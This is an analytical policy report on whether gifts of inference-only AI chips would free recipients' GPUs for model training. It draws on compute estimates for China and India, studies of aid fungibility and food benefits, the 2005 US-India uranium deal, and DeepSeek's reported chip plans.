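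Even for training, the on-paper figures may be badly wrong. Zakaria counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77 of an H100, five times his figure for the H20. Yet ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates the 910C slightly below the H20 for training. If that is right, China's 650,000 or so 910Cs are worth fewer than 100,000 H100s in training, rather than the half a million in the table. A donor would want to time a real training job on the chip before relying on either number.

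Official statistics often use other units. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives China's own figure for June 2025 as 788 exaflops, or 788 billion billion calculations a second, in 16-bit arithmetic. That equals roughly 800,000 H100s. Misreading the figure as 8-bit would give 400,000, because an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit calculations a second as 16-bit ones.

### India and smaller holders

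India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, had 38,231 GPUs on 25 March 2026, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). The government's Digital India page, updated on 5 November, still lists more than 38,000. Start-ups and universities book them at subsidised rates.

The figure of 38,231 leaves out accelerators that private companies in India keep for themselves. It also has no breakdown by chip model, so nobody can convert it to H100e. It may include GPUs that providers have promised but not yet installed. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports that, as of June 2025, the mission had approved 34,333 GPUs and installed about 17,300. A gift could free at most 38,231 accelerators from this pool, and probably far fewer, because one of the mission's aims is to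 let Indian companies train their own models.

If a state has few accelerators, a single lease abroad can involve more chips than it has at home. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a state owns 400 accelerators and uses 250 of them for serving. If one of its companies also rents 700 H100s abroad to run a chatbot, the gift could free up to 950 chips, not the 250 a donor would get by counting only domestic chips. A lease of that size would fall below the threshold of the new American rule even if the tenant were Chinese, so officials might well miss it.

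### What developers use their chips for

The best evidence on how a developer divides its computing comes from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, which published its accounts in 2026 before selling shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Serving free users took up to another $640 million by the outlet's own estimate, which would bring serving to about a third of the total. Anthropic's staff also use Claude, and the company counts that inference as research.

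Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025, which gives inference a similar share of 40%. Although the share fell in 2026, Anthropic's spending on serving customers more than doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. A donor who tracked only the share would wrongly conclude that S was shrinking.

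Only part of the remaining money went to training new flagship models. According to Epoch AI, final training runs are a small part of research spending on compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and much of the remainder pays for experiments. Epoch AI also warns that a dollar of research spending may buy less actual computation, because research tends to use chips less fully.

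One company's split is a poor guide to a country's. Anthropic is competing to build the next model, while a country also has banks, shops and ministries that only run models. Developers further behind the leaders can skip many experiments because they can see which ideas have already worked. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading developers, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares have been growing.

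Corvino estimated how China's chips are split between serving and training from their workloads. For serving, he added up chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses, which together need about 237,000 H100e running nonstop. He assumes serving chips are busy only about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e for this work. For training, he started from the computing that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised it by half for likely under-reporting, and scaled it up to all Chinese developers. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year, which would take about 128,000 H100e if training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity.

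On these figures, serving takes 77% of the chips in regular use, compared with about a third at Anthropic. The 77% is rough because Corvino based his utilisation rates on conversations and common estimates rather than measurements. Still, a donor who applied Anthropic's share to the same chips would estimate S at under 190,000, less than half of Corvino's figure.

Even his 431,000 is too high as a limit for most gifts. It includes recommendation systems and a loose category of surveillance, military and industrial uses. These uses account for 75,000 of the 237,000 H100e, and a chip designed for language models could take over little of that work. Without them, S falls to about 295,000. If the donated chips can load new weights, the donor must add back the accelerators that generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

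The timing of the count also matters. A cluster may train models at full capacity for weeks and then serve users until the next training run. An inventory taken between runs would count its accelerators as serving users, even though they would return to training anyway.

Corvino's total of 2.8 million H100e depends on his assumption that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, since serving and training together account for only about 558,000 H100e. The total would be 5.6 million if 10% were working and 1.9 million if 30% were, so his close agreement with Zakaria does little to confirm either estimate. If four-fifths of the chips are idle and fit for training, China already has plenty to train on, and releasing a few hundred thousand more would change little. Such a surplus is hard to reconcile with the queues at Zhipu and DeepSeek, unless most of the idle chips are still in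 transit, awaiting installation or unsuitable for the work.

### How many released chips can train

ChinaTalk separately counts the Chinese computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which gives a rough guide to the usable share, u, for the largest runs. Rented chips make up a third of the power in those clusters and a fifth of all Chinese computing power. If 1.2 million H100e are rented, the total would be six million, with about 3.6 million in large clusters. Without the rented chips, 2.4 million of the remaining 4.8 million, or half, would be in large clusters.

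Half is probably too high for the average chip on serving, since developers keep their best clusters for training. But the recipient can choose to free the best clusters it uses for serving. It can install the donated chips wherever there is power, move that serving onto them, and leave its scattered accelerators serving as before. So u may be close to 100% for a small gift and fall as the gift grows and the good clusters run out. The recipient must be able to redirect its users' requests, but it needs no new buildings.

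Scattered chips can still help with training by running small experiments, which make up a good part of research, or by generating attempts for reinforcement learning. A donor can use a low u for these chips if it is worried about the largest runs, but needs a higher u if it is worried about all training.

Several obstacles remain for a recipient that wants to use everything it has released:

- **Ownership.** The chips may belong to companies that don't train models, or to rivals that won't share. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes China's allocation of AI chips among companies as inefficient, and reports that Beijing is building a national network to pool computing from public and private data centres. A state can also rent the chips or order their owners to lend them. That takes contracts rather than construction, so it is probably the quickest repair.
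- **Location.** Pooling on paper does not bring chips together. India's GPUs belong to 14 providers in six cities, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*, which makes an average of about 2,700 for each provider. For one very large run, the recipient would have to move chips to a site with enough power and fast connections. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives an idea of the scale. It expects this data centre in Inner Mongolia to grow from 81,000 H100e in November 2026 to 141,000 in early 2028, at an extra cost of $6.9 billion and with 181 megawatts more power. The cost presumably includes new chips, so a recipient that already had them would pay less, but it might still wait a year or more.
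- **Memory.** A chip's fast memory is part of its package, and the owner cannot add more. The recipient can spread the model over more chips, but they then have to exchange more data, so this works only where the connections are good.
- **Software.** Chinese chips run on software that Epoch AI describes as unstable and poorly documented. Developers can train on them at a higher cost, and it expects them to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.
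- **Repairs.** Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, and Zakaria regards it as an open question how well other engineers could keep one running.

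## How much of a gift replaces existing provision: evidence from aid and nuclear fuel

A recipient that could use every freed accelerator for training might still keep many of them serving users, because it wants more of both. The displacement share, d, depends on how it divides the gain between the two. Nobody has measured d for inference-only chips, but economists have long studied whether a government that receives money for schools spends more on schools or moves its own money elsewhere. A similar dispute arose in 2005 over supplying uranium to India.

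### When a gift in kind acts like money

A gift in kind is a gift of a particular good, such as food or fuel. Suppose a household spends $400 a month on food and then receives $200 in vouchers that buy only food. It can use the vouchers for half its groceries and spend the $200 it saves on anything else, just as if it had received cash. Economists call such a gift fungible. The restriction to food matters only if the household, given cash instead, would spend less than $200 on food.

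In *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu apply this reasoning to a government that buys two goods, education and defence. Aid for education lets the government buy more of both. The only limit is that it cannot spend more on defence than its whole budget before the aid, because the aid pays only for education.

Inference-only chips have the same limit. The recipient can never train on more general-purpose accelerators than it owns, but below that limit it can divide its computing between training and inference as freely as if the donor had sent chips that do both.

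Suppose a recipient has 10,000 GPUs and uses 4,000 to train models and 6,000 to serve them. A donor gives it inference-only chips that can do the serving work of 5,000 GPUs, which raises its total capacity to the equivalent of 15,000. If it keeps 40% of its capacity in training, it will train on 6,000 GPUs, so it moves 2,000 over from serving. The remaining 4,000 serving GPUs and the donated chips together provide 9,000 GPUs' worth of serving, 50% more than before. Of the 5,000 GPUs' worth donated, 2,000 replaced existing serving and 3,000 added to it, so d is 2,000/5,000, or 0.4.

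A gift that acts exactly like money therefore has a displacement share, d, well below one. The share would equal one only if the recipient wanted no extra serving. Training still grows by half in this benchmark, though, which is hardly reassuring for a donor.

The same rule holds for gifts of up to 15,000 GPUs' worth of serving. A gift of that size brings the recipient's total to the equivalent of 25,000 GPUs, of which it wants 10,000 for training. That is every GPU it owns, so any further donated chips can only add to serving. Because a recipient with more capacity wants more of both training and serving, a gift can be more than twice as large as its existing serving and still have the same effect as a gift of money.

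The benchmark varies a great deal with the share of compute the recipient already uses for serving. Corvino's estimate that serving takes 77% of the Chinese chips in regular use would give d = 0.23. At Anthropic, where serving takes about a third of the spending on compute, the same reasoning gives about 0.67.

### What moves the share away from the benchmark

The benchmark assumes that a recipient would split new chips between training and inference in the same proportion as its existing ones, but it may not. Let t be the share of any extra general-purpose capacity that the recipient would put into training. A company that is turning users away might put only 20% of new capacity into training until it can serve them. Then t is 0.2, and in the example 1,000 GPUs move from inference to training instead of 2,000.

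Extra serving capacity can also make training more worthwhile, because a better model earns more for a company that can offer it to a million customers than for one that can reach only a thousand. If the gift raised t to 0.6 for this reason, 3,000 GPUs would move to training. A recipient might well clear its queue in the first months and then look for a better model to sell, so an estimate of d made soon after delivery could be too low.

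Separate budgets work differently, because they stop the recipient from acting on its preferences. A ministry that receives donated chips may have no authority over accelerators in a private company, and a company may give its product and research teams fixed allotments. Feyzioglu and colleagues handle this by supposing that a government treats only a fraction of a gift, φ (phi), as free to use anywhere. The rest it adds to the purpose the donor chose. For chips, this gives:

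d = φ × t

If φ is 0.5 and t is 0.4, d is 0.2 and 1,000 GPUs move to training. Studies of aid and food benefits can help estimate φ but not t, because how much a government wants new roads is unrelated to how much it wants training.

### Earmarked aid to governments

Feyzioglu and colleagues estimated φ from the budgets of 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990. They matched each government's spending on a sector with the cheap loans it had received for that sector, and controlled for things like national income, infant mortality and neighbouring countries' military spending. They then compared how much spending on the sector rose with a dollar of loans for it and with a dollar from any other source. φ was 1 if the two increases were equal, because the loan had then acted like ordinary money, and 0 if a dollar of loans raised spending on the sector by the full dollar.

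A dollar lent for energy raised spending on energy by 36 cents, which gives a φ of 0.65. Loans for agriculture did not raise spending on agriculture, and φ was about 1. A dollar lent for transport and communications raised spending in that sector by 92 cents, and φ could not be distinguished from zero. The estimates for education and health were too imprecise to show whether governments diverted loans, although the paper lists education among the sectors where they did, based on a second method and only one of the two sets of spending data.

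Feyzioglu and colleagues are unsure why transport was different. They suggest that lenders often made the government pay part of the cost, and that transport projects come in large pieces that a government cannot easily trim. Accelerators come in thousands of identical units, so a recipient can cut its own serving by any amount. In that respect, chips resemble farm spending more than a railway. But a donor could copy the matching requirement, for example by setting a service floor, under which the recipient commits to keep a stated number of its own accelerators on serving.

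The study's defence result is the closest to the worry about training. It found no evidence that aid raised military spending, but it could easily have missed an effect of the expected size. Governments in the sample spent about 11 cents of each additional dollar on defence, so a fully fungible loan should have added about 11 cents per dollar lent to defence spending. The standard errors on the estimates for energy, agriculture and transport loans were roughly 25 to 30 cents. A freed accelerator also has far fewer uses than freed money, which can pay for clinics, tanks or a tax cut. Training is the obvious remaining use if the recipient already has enough capacity to serve models.

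A donor might try to prevent diversion by requiring the government to keep up its own spending, but the donor then has to know what the government would have spent without the aid. Feyzioglu and colleagues doubt that donors can usually establish this, because budgets swing from year to year, several donors may fund the same sector, and some aid never passes through the government's accounts. A chip donor has the same problem with a recipient whose stock is growing quickly and includes rented or smuggled accelerators.

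### How far to trust the aid estimates

The estimates for individual sectors are fragile. When Feyzioglu and colleagues estimated all the sectors together, φ for agriculture was 1.90 in the central government spending data. Taken literally, governments withdrew nearly two dollars of their own for every dollar they received, which is impossible under the model. The sample was also limited to the 14 countries with sufficiently complete records. In those countries, a dollar of aid raised total government spending by 95 cents, but in a wider group of 38 countries it raised spending by only 33 cents, with the rest going to lower taxes.

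The estimates of φ have biases in both directions. The sector data covered loans but no grants, and if countries that received more loans also received more grants, the study credited loans with spending that grants had paid for, which would make φ too low. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, a study of aid for education and health, identifies an opposite bias in earlier research, which mixed aid that appears in the recipient's budget with aid that does not. If a donor hires doctors directly and the government goes on spending as before, the government's accounts show no increase. A researcher who counts the donor's money as aid will then conclude that the government diverted all of it, which makes φ too high. When researchers separated the two kinds of aid, technical help paid for by donors did not seem to displace much of the government's own spending.

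A donor of chips could make the same mistake if it counted only the recipient's own accelerators used for serving and left out donated chips running in a separate data centre. An unchanged count would mean that every donated chip had added to serving, but it would look as if the gift had failed.

Results also differ between countries. Earlier work that Feyzioglu and colleagues review found no diversion of aid between sectors in Indonesia but a great deal in the Dominican Republic.

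Comparing places within a country avoids some of these problems. According to the World Bank's *Funding what the donor intended*, the Bank financed a project to rehabilitate 5,000 kilometres of rural roads in Vietnam. *Do donors get what they paid for?* reports that a simple comparison of changes in areas with and without the project put its net contribution close to zero, as if local governments had moved all their own road money elsewhere. The paper qualifies this result after controlling better for differences between the areas.

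Dominique van de Walle and Ren Mu returned to the project in *Fungibility and the flypaper effect of project aid*. They matched communities in the project with similar ones outside it and compared how their roads had changed. The project led to less rehabilitation than the World Bank intended, but also to more new roads. The study found no effect on other kinds of infrastructure, according to the World Bank's *How do we know we get what we pay for*. Local governments had apparently shifted money from repairing roads to building them, but kept it in the road sector. Economists call this the flypaper effect because the money sticks to the sector it was given to.

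The Vietnamese result is somewhat encouraging for a donor of chips. A recipient given new capacity for chatbots might move its GPUs to video generation, which is still serving and does not help it train models. But local officials who want roads will look for other roads to build, whereas a company that wants to lead in AI may see serving and training as parts of one business and move the freed GPUs to training.

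### Food benefits in the United States

The most precise measurements come from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which gives poor American households a monthly benefit that they can spend only on groceries. Most of these households already spend more on food than the benefit covers, so by the standard theory it should affect their spending just as cash would.

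Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, tested this with purchase records from nearly half a million regular customers of a grocery chain. They estimated the effect in three ways:

- **Joining the programme.** About 24,000 households in the data started to receive benefits, at just over $200 a month on average. Their spending on eligible food at the chain rose by about $110.
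- **Leaving it.** Families have to prove periodically that they still qualify, so many lose their benefits after a multiple of six months, whether or not their needs have changed then. In the month after each six-month mark, average benefits fell by about $12 more than in the following month, and food spending by $6 to $7 more.
- **Changes in the law.** Congress raised benefits in 2008 and 2009. Food spending rose by 53 cents for each extra dollar.

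All three methods give 50 to 60 cents of extra food spending for each dollar of benefit. Hastings and Shapiro used petrol prices to estimate the effect of cash. In 2007 the families that bought the most fuel spent almost $100 a month more on it, yet they showed no sign of cutting back on food. An extra dollar of cash raises food spending by 10 cents at most. The difference between benefits and cash persisted among households that had spent more on food than their benefit was worth, for whom the two should have been interchangeable.

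A benefit that acted like money would have added 10 cents of food per dollar, and one that families treated purely as extra food would have added a dollar. The measured increase of 50 to 60 cents is about halfway between these, so φ is about 0.5. Hastings and Shapiro attribute this to mental accounting, the habit of setting aside money from different sources for different purposes. Visitors to a food pantry in Rhode Island often planned to use extra benefits differently from extra cash.

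Other studies give different estimates of the effect. Hastings and Shapiro cite research on the original introduction of food stamps that found only 16 to 32 cents of extra food per dollar, which it could not distinguish from the effect of cash. A study of a 2013 benefit cut found 30 cents, and an analysis of emergency benefits during the pandemic, summarised in Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, found about 50 cents. The lower estimates would put φ between about 0.75 and 0.95.

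The table applies some of these estimates to the recipient with 10,000 GPUs, keeping t at 0.4. The last column is illustrative, since nobody has shown that φ is the same for chips as for food or farm loans.

| Gift | Extra spending on the intended purpose, per dollar | φ | GPUs moved to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture loans (Feyzioglu and colleagues) | none | about 1 | 2,000 |
| Energy loans (Feyzioglu and colleagues) | $0.36 | 0.65 | 1,300 |
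| Food benefits (Hastings and Shapiro) | $0.50 to $0.60 | about 0.5 | about 1,000 |
| Transport loans (Feyzioglu and colleagues) | $0.92 | 0.09 | about 200 |

For a state or company that badly wants to train, the food figure is probably too low. A family gains little from working out the best use of every dollar, but a large AI developer employs people to decide how to use each accelerator. Mental accounting therefore seems unlikely to keep thousands of expensive GPUs on inference for long. Separate ownership could keep them there, especially if the donated chips go to a health ministry and the GPUs belong to companies that never pay for the ministry's computing. A donor that knows of no such barrier should plan on φ = 1.

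### Uranium for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen civil nuclear trade between the United States and India. India had nuclear weapons and had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March 2006 India published a plan to import fuel for some of its power reactors and place them under safeguards, the inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in civil use. Eight other power reactors would remain outside safeguards.

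Most of India's power reactors ran on natural uranium from its own mines. Irradiating the same uranium for a shorter time yields plutonium for bombs. Critics argued that every tonne India imported for its inspected reactors would free a tonne of its own for weapons. Joseph Cirincione of the Center for American Progress claimed that India could raise its output from 6–10 bombs a year to several dozen. Some Indians had proposed something similar. Rediff, an Indian news site, quoted advice that India classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imports and save its own uranium for making plutonium.

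This is the substitution effect with uranium in place of chips. Inspecting the imported fuel would not reveal it, just as inspecting donated chips would not reveal that other chips had been freed for training.

*Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) examines how the deal could change India's capacity to produce plutonium. It estimates the extra weapons-grade plutonium that imports would make possible in the uninspected power reactors, and the output of a plutonium-producing fast breeder reactor that India was building outside safeguards. These estimates of capacity do not establish how much India would choose to produce.

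*Atoms for War?* (Tellis 2006), a Carnegie Endowment report and the best-known reply to the critics, argues that the deal would not affect India's ability to build a larger arsenal. Its figures can be used to check the critics' arithmetic. India's power reactors needed about 478 tonnes of uranium a year, including about 209 tonnes for the reactors then running that India was opening to inspection, so imports could free about 209 tonnes a year. The two small reactors that made India's weapons plutonium together used only 31 to 38 tonnes a year and could not absorb much more.

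India would therefore have had to use a power reactor to turn the freed uranium into plutonium quickly. By Tellis's figures, one of the common 220-megawatt reactors would use about 203 tonnes of uranium a year and produce 178 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for almost 30 bombs at six kilograms each. The claimed several dozen bombs a year was about the most the freed uranium could support if India converted a reactor to make weapons-grade plutonium.

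Tellis gives practical reasons why it would not. Plutonium for weapons has to come out of the reactor after a short time, so the operator has to change the fuel much more often. The refuelling machines would have to work at nearly five times their normal rate, which they were not designed to do. If the operator kept to the normal rate, electricity output would fall by about 85 to 90%, and India was already short of power. India would also need a new factory to make that much fuel.

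He also argues that uranium did not limit India's arsenal. India had nearly 55,000 tonnes of well-established reserves, while its existing and planned reactors needed less than 15,000 tonnes over their lifetimes. It could reach an arsenal of 200 to 250 weapons with about a fiftieth of the reserves. It was also producing far less plutonium than its reprocessing plants could handle, which he takes as evidence that it wanted only a modest deterrent.

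Uranium must be mined and milled before it can fuel a reactor, which weakens the argument from reserves. Tellis acknowledges a shortage but attributes it to limited mining and milling, which India was already expanding. *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (2007), by the American national laboratory PNNL, reported that India's Planning Commission had confirmed the shortage and that reactors were running at ever lower shares of their capacity. According to Rediff, an Indian official had told the BBC in July 2005 that fuel would last only until the end of 2006. Imports therefore relieved a real fuel shortage for at least several years.

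But India could also use the freed uranium to make more electricity, because it had power reactors outside the inspections that were short of fuel. Similarly, a company with a queue of users could use donated inference chips to serve more of them. The weapons programme may also have had ways around a shortage. Branger, Andersson and colleagues point out in *Plutonium Production under Uranium Constraint* that a state can recycle the uranium it recovers from used fuel.

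Critics also argued that the deal broke the treaty, which forbids members to help "in any way" a state without recognised nuclear weapons to make them, because freeing uranium was a form of help. Tellis answered that all resources are fungible to some degree, so on this reading selling India oil would also break the treaty. That is a good objection to an absolute ban on indirect help, but some kinds of help replace domestic uranium more directly than others. Imported uranium replaces it tonne for tonne, while oil would first have to replace nuclear electricity. Inference-only chips are likewise a much closer substitute for GPUs than money or cheap electricity.

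Some members of Congress wanted conditions on India's own nuclear material. An opinion article in National Review (2006) predicted proposals that India stop producing material for bombs or limit its military use of domestic uranium. Tellis thought India would never have accepted a deal that ended its production of bomb material.

### What India did afterwards

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that set common rules for nuclear exports, exempted India from some of those rules in September 2008. India then reached cooperation agreements with many foreign suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

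*Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* calculates that the two dedicated reactors had produced about 779 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium by 2008, of which 648 kilograms remained, enough for about 130 weapons. A single power reactor making plutonium full time could have produced 779 kilograms in less than five years. Yet the Institute for Science and International Security (2015) described India's weapons plutonium at the end of 2014 as coming mainly from small dedicated reactors, with a smaller amount from power reactors. This is evidence against the surge that critics feared.

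It is not strong evidence against a smaller effect. India does not publish its plutonium stocks, so outsiders estimate them from how the reactors probably ran. If the dedicated reactors had averaged only half their capacity, their total by 2008 would have been about 570 kilograms, which differs from the estimate above by more than a converted power reactor makes in a year. No one knows how much plutonium India would have made without the deal. India still has the means to make more. South Asian Voices (2026) reports that several heavy-water reactors remain outside safeguards, their used fuel is piling up, and the breeder reactor has started a sustained chain reaction.

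The substitution effect would probably be larger with chips than India's record suggests. India's weapons reactors used only 6 or 7% of the uranium the country needed, so the arsenal could grow without taking much fuel from power stations. Training takes a far larger share of a developer's computing, and a shortage of accelerators limits it directly. Switching uses is also easier with chips. If India had converted a power reactor to make plutonium, it would have lost most of the reactor's electricity or worn out the refuelling machines. A GPU can switch from serving to training with a software change, although the recipient may still have to bring scattered chips together.

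Political restraint may not apply to AI either. India said it wanted a minimum deterrent, and a state with enough weapons to deter its enemies has some reason to stop. A state trying to catch up with the leading AI developers has no similar reason to stop while the leaders keep improving their models. Reactors also use up their fuel, so a supplier that suspects a breach can withhold the next shipment, whereas donated chips can go on freeing accelerators for years.

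## What AI developers do when inference chips become available

In early 2025 DeepSeek was moving GPUs from serving to research and training every night, when fewer people used its models. On 1 March it published an account of the system that ran its V3 and R1 models, with figures for 24 hours at the end of February. 智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology news site, reports that serving occupied an average of 226.75 nodes and a peak of 278. A node is a server with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Moving nodes from serving to training required no new hardware, because DeepSeek had also trained V3 on H800s and served its models at the same numerical precision it used in training.

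The published figures are consistent with each other. At eight GPUs per node, 226.75 nodes contain 1,814 GPUs. techpartner.news' *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* reports that DeepSeek put the day's cost at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each H800. Dividing that cost by $2 and by 24 hours also gives 1,814 GPUs. Both the node count and the cost come from DeepSeek, so the match rules out a reporting error but does not confirm the number of GPUs.

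Average use was 51.25 nodes (410 GPUs) below the peak. If DeepSeek set aside 278 nodes for serving and lent out the idle ones, research and training had an average of 410 GPUs over the day. DeepSeek did not say how it divided that time between training runs and experiments.

Because of this pattern, average use over the day, 1,814 GPUs, is a better measure of the serving stock, S, than peak use. An inspector who visited at the busiest hour would find 2,224 GPUs on serving, 23% more than the average, but a gift can free only the hours that GPUs spend on serving, since research already has the others. To free all those hours, the donated chips must be able to handle the peak load. If they could do the work of only 1,814 GPUs, 410 of DeepSeek's own would still be serving at the peak.

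### What 1,814 GPUs could train

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. If donated chips had taken over all the serving, the 1,814 freed GPUs could have repeated that training in 1,537 hours, or about 64 days. The original run used 2,048 H800s, so DeepSeek was using almost as many GPUs to serve users in February 2025 as it had used to train the model. The 410 GPUs that it already recovered on average would need about 283 days to repeat the training.

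The 64 days are a best case. The estimate assumes that the freed GPUs are well connected and run without interruption, and V3's GPU-hours exclude the research and failed experiments that came before the final run.

How much 1,814 GPUs would have added to DeepSeek's training depends on how many others it was already using for training. SemiAnalysis' *deepseek debates* estimates that the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, spread over several places. It shared them with High-Flyer, its parent hedge fund, which also used them for trading. On that estimate, serving took about 9% of the GPUs, far below Anthropic's share of roughly a third. Moving all 1,814 to training would have increased the number of GPUs used for training by 10% if every other GPU was already training, and by 36% if only 5,000 were.

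### Lending GPUs automatically

Engineers have built software to make such transfers routine. *EasyScale* (2022) describes a training system in a working cluster of more than 3,000 GPUs, previously reserved for serving models and for developers' own use. Over one day in late 2021, training jobs used an average of 459 GPUs that would otherwise have been idle, or about 15% of the cluster. When users returned, the training jobs released GPUs within seconds, and once demand fell, they took back the idle ones within five minutes. Serving interrupted training jobs 362 times that day, but none failed as a result.

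*Aryl* (2022) covers the more usual arrangement, in which a company runs separate clusters for serving and training. GPUs in the serving cluster sit idle while training jobs queue for the other cluster, so Aryl's software lends the idle servers to training. In tests on 64 GPUs and a simulation based on more than 50,000 real jobs, training jobs spent about 35% less time queuing on average and finished in about a third less time.

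These results make it unlikely that technical barriers would keep freed GPUs on serving. They also show that some companies had training work waiting. However, the jobs in both studies could grow and shrink as GPUs came and went, while a run to train a leading model needs thousands of GPUs together for weeks. Donated inference chips would help more with such a run than borrowed GPU hours do, because the recipient could move its GPUs from serving to training permanently. Aryl's starting point suggests that a company with separate clusters for training and serving may leave freed GPUs idle until someone reorganises them.

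### DeepSeek's Huawei order

A large delivery of chips for serving would be closer to a gift than night-time lending, which shows what a developer does when demand falls. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*, which summarises the report, DeepSeek intends to run its models on them and has no current plan to use them for training. It had explored training on Huawei chips but continued to rely on Nvidia's.

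Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* notes that neither company has confirmed the order, and that Huawei designed the chip for training as well as for generating text. DeepSeek's reported plan to use it for inference is therefore a choice. The plan is sensible for a company that owns both Huawei and Nvidia chips, because the Ascend is further behind Nvidia in training than in inference. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) also reports that training on Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. A recipient of chips that could not train at all would have even more reason to divide the work this way.

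However, the plan does not establish that any Nvidia chips will stop being used for serving. At about four Ascends to one GB300, the order could do the serving work of 40,000 GB300s. According to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, the leaked transcript of founder Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors puts DeepSeek's Nvidia stock at the equivalent of about 20,000 older H-series chips. Even if all of them were serving, and each did as much as a GB300, the Huawei chips could replace them with half their capacity left over, so the displacement share, d, would be at most 0.5. If DeepSeek still used only about 1,800 GPUs for serving, d would be below 0.05.

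A low d would not make the order harmless, though, since it could still release every GPU that DeepSeek had on serving.

Nobody will see the full result for some time. Huawei expected to make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026 because of shortages of memory and other parts, and Mint reports that filling the order could take more than a year. The 160,000 chips are also only part of what DeepSeek wants for the site. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) puts the site's target power consumption on the scale of a gigawatt.

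### What Liang reportedly told investors

The transcript is the only detailed evidence of how DeepSeek might choose between serving and training. OKDIARIO dates the meeting to 20 May 2026, and DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) published long extracts, in which Liang tells investors that the company wants to train larger models and that only a lack of computing power stops it. He calls its consumer and business products by-products of the effort to build general AI. He adds that DeepSeek did not try hard to keep or make money from the many users who arrived in early 2025.

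If Liang was being frank, DeepSeek would put a large share of any extra computing power into training. He said employees are meant to have about half their time for their own ideas, and can start work on them without permission if there is enough computing power. They would therefore quickly put freed GPUs to use, even GPUs too scattered for a large training run. But Liang was raising money, some of it for computers, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. He also told investors that the company had to earn enough to survive.

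Liang also claimed that doubling DeepSeek's prices would hardly reduce the number of tokens customers used. If so, a gift that made serving cheaper would not attract much extra use through lower prices, and more of the donated capacity would replace existing serving, raising the displacement share. Demand can still grow for other reasons, such as a better model. OKDIARIO reports that DeepSeek was preparing surcharges for peak hours, which suggests that it was short of capacity at those times.

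Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's earlier supply of about 16,000 Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to DeepSeek's smaller V4 model. He puts demand from paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting the free chatbot. The Huawei chips could therefore plausibly be handling most of DeepSeek's serving already, in which case the larger order would free few more Nvidia chips.

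But 張 reports in *DeepSeek投資者交流會內容曝光 梁文鋒直指Nvidia護城河快速瓦解* that Liang said the 16,000 chips were for getting the software and tools around them to work. That sounds more like a trial than a transfer of the whole service. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues had found that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware. None of these accounts gives the number of Nvidia chips used for serving before and after the Huawei chips arrived.

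The division of work may not last. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, citing two people, reports that Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. This account may come from the same meeting as the transcript, so it is not necessarily independent evidence. It is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's later report, because Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for that same quarter and meant it partly for training. Perhaps DeepSeek changed its plans, or perhaps it intends to start with serving and move some of the chips to training once the software improves, which it could not do with a true inference-only chip.

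### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, appears to be moving toward a similar division. It was reportedly designing its own inference chips in June 2026, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026).

The Carnegie Endowment reported that ByteDance and Alibaba appear to train their most advanced models in South-East Asia, far from the data centres that serve Chinese users. If inference chips free GPUs in China, ByteDance cannot simply add those GPUs to a training run in Malaysia, but it could use them for experiments or to build a second training cluster in China. It would have more reason to build one if it lost access to the chips it uses abroad.

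Government policy explains part of the division. eWeek, citing Reuters, reports that about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy Nvidia's H200, but none had received any because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases. A company may serve its users on domestic chips because it can't get enough Nvidia ones. If so, how it divides its chips is weak evidence of what it would do with a free choice.

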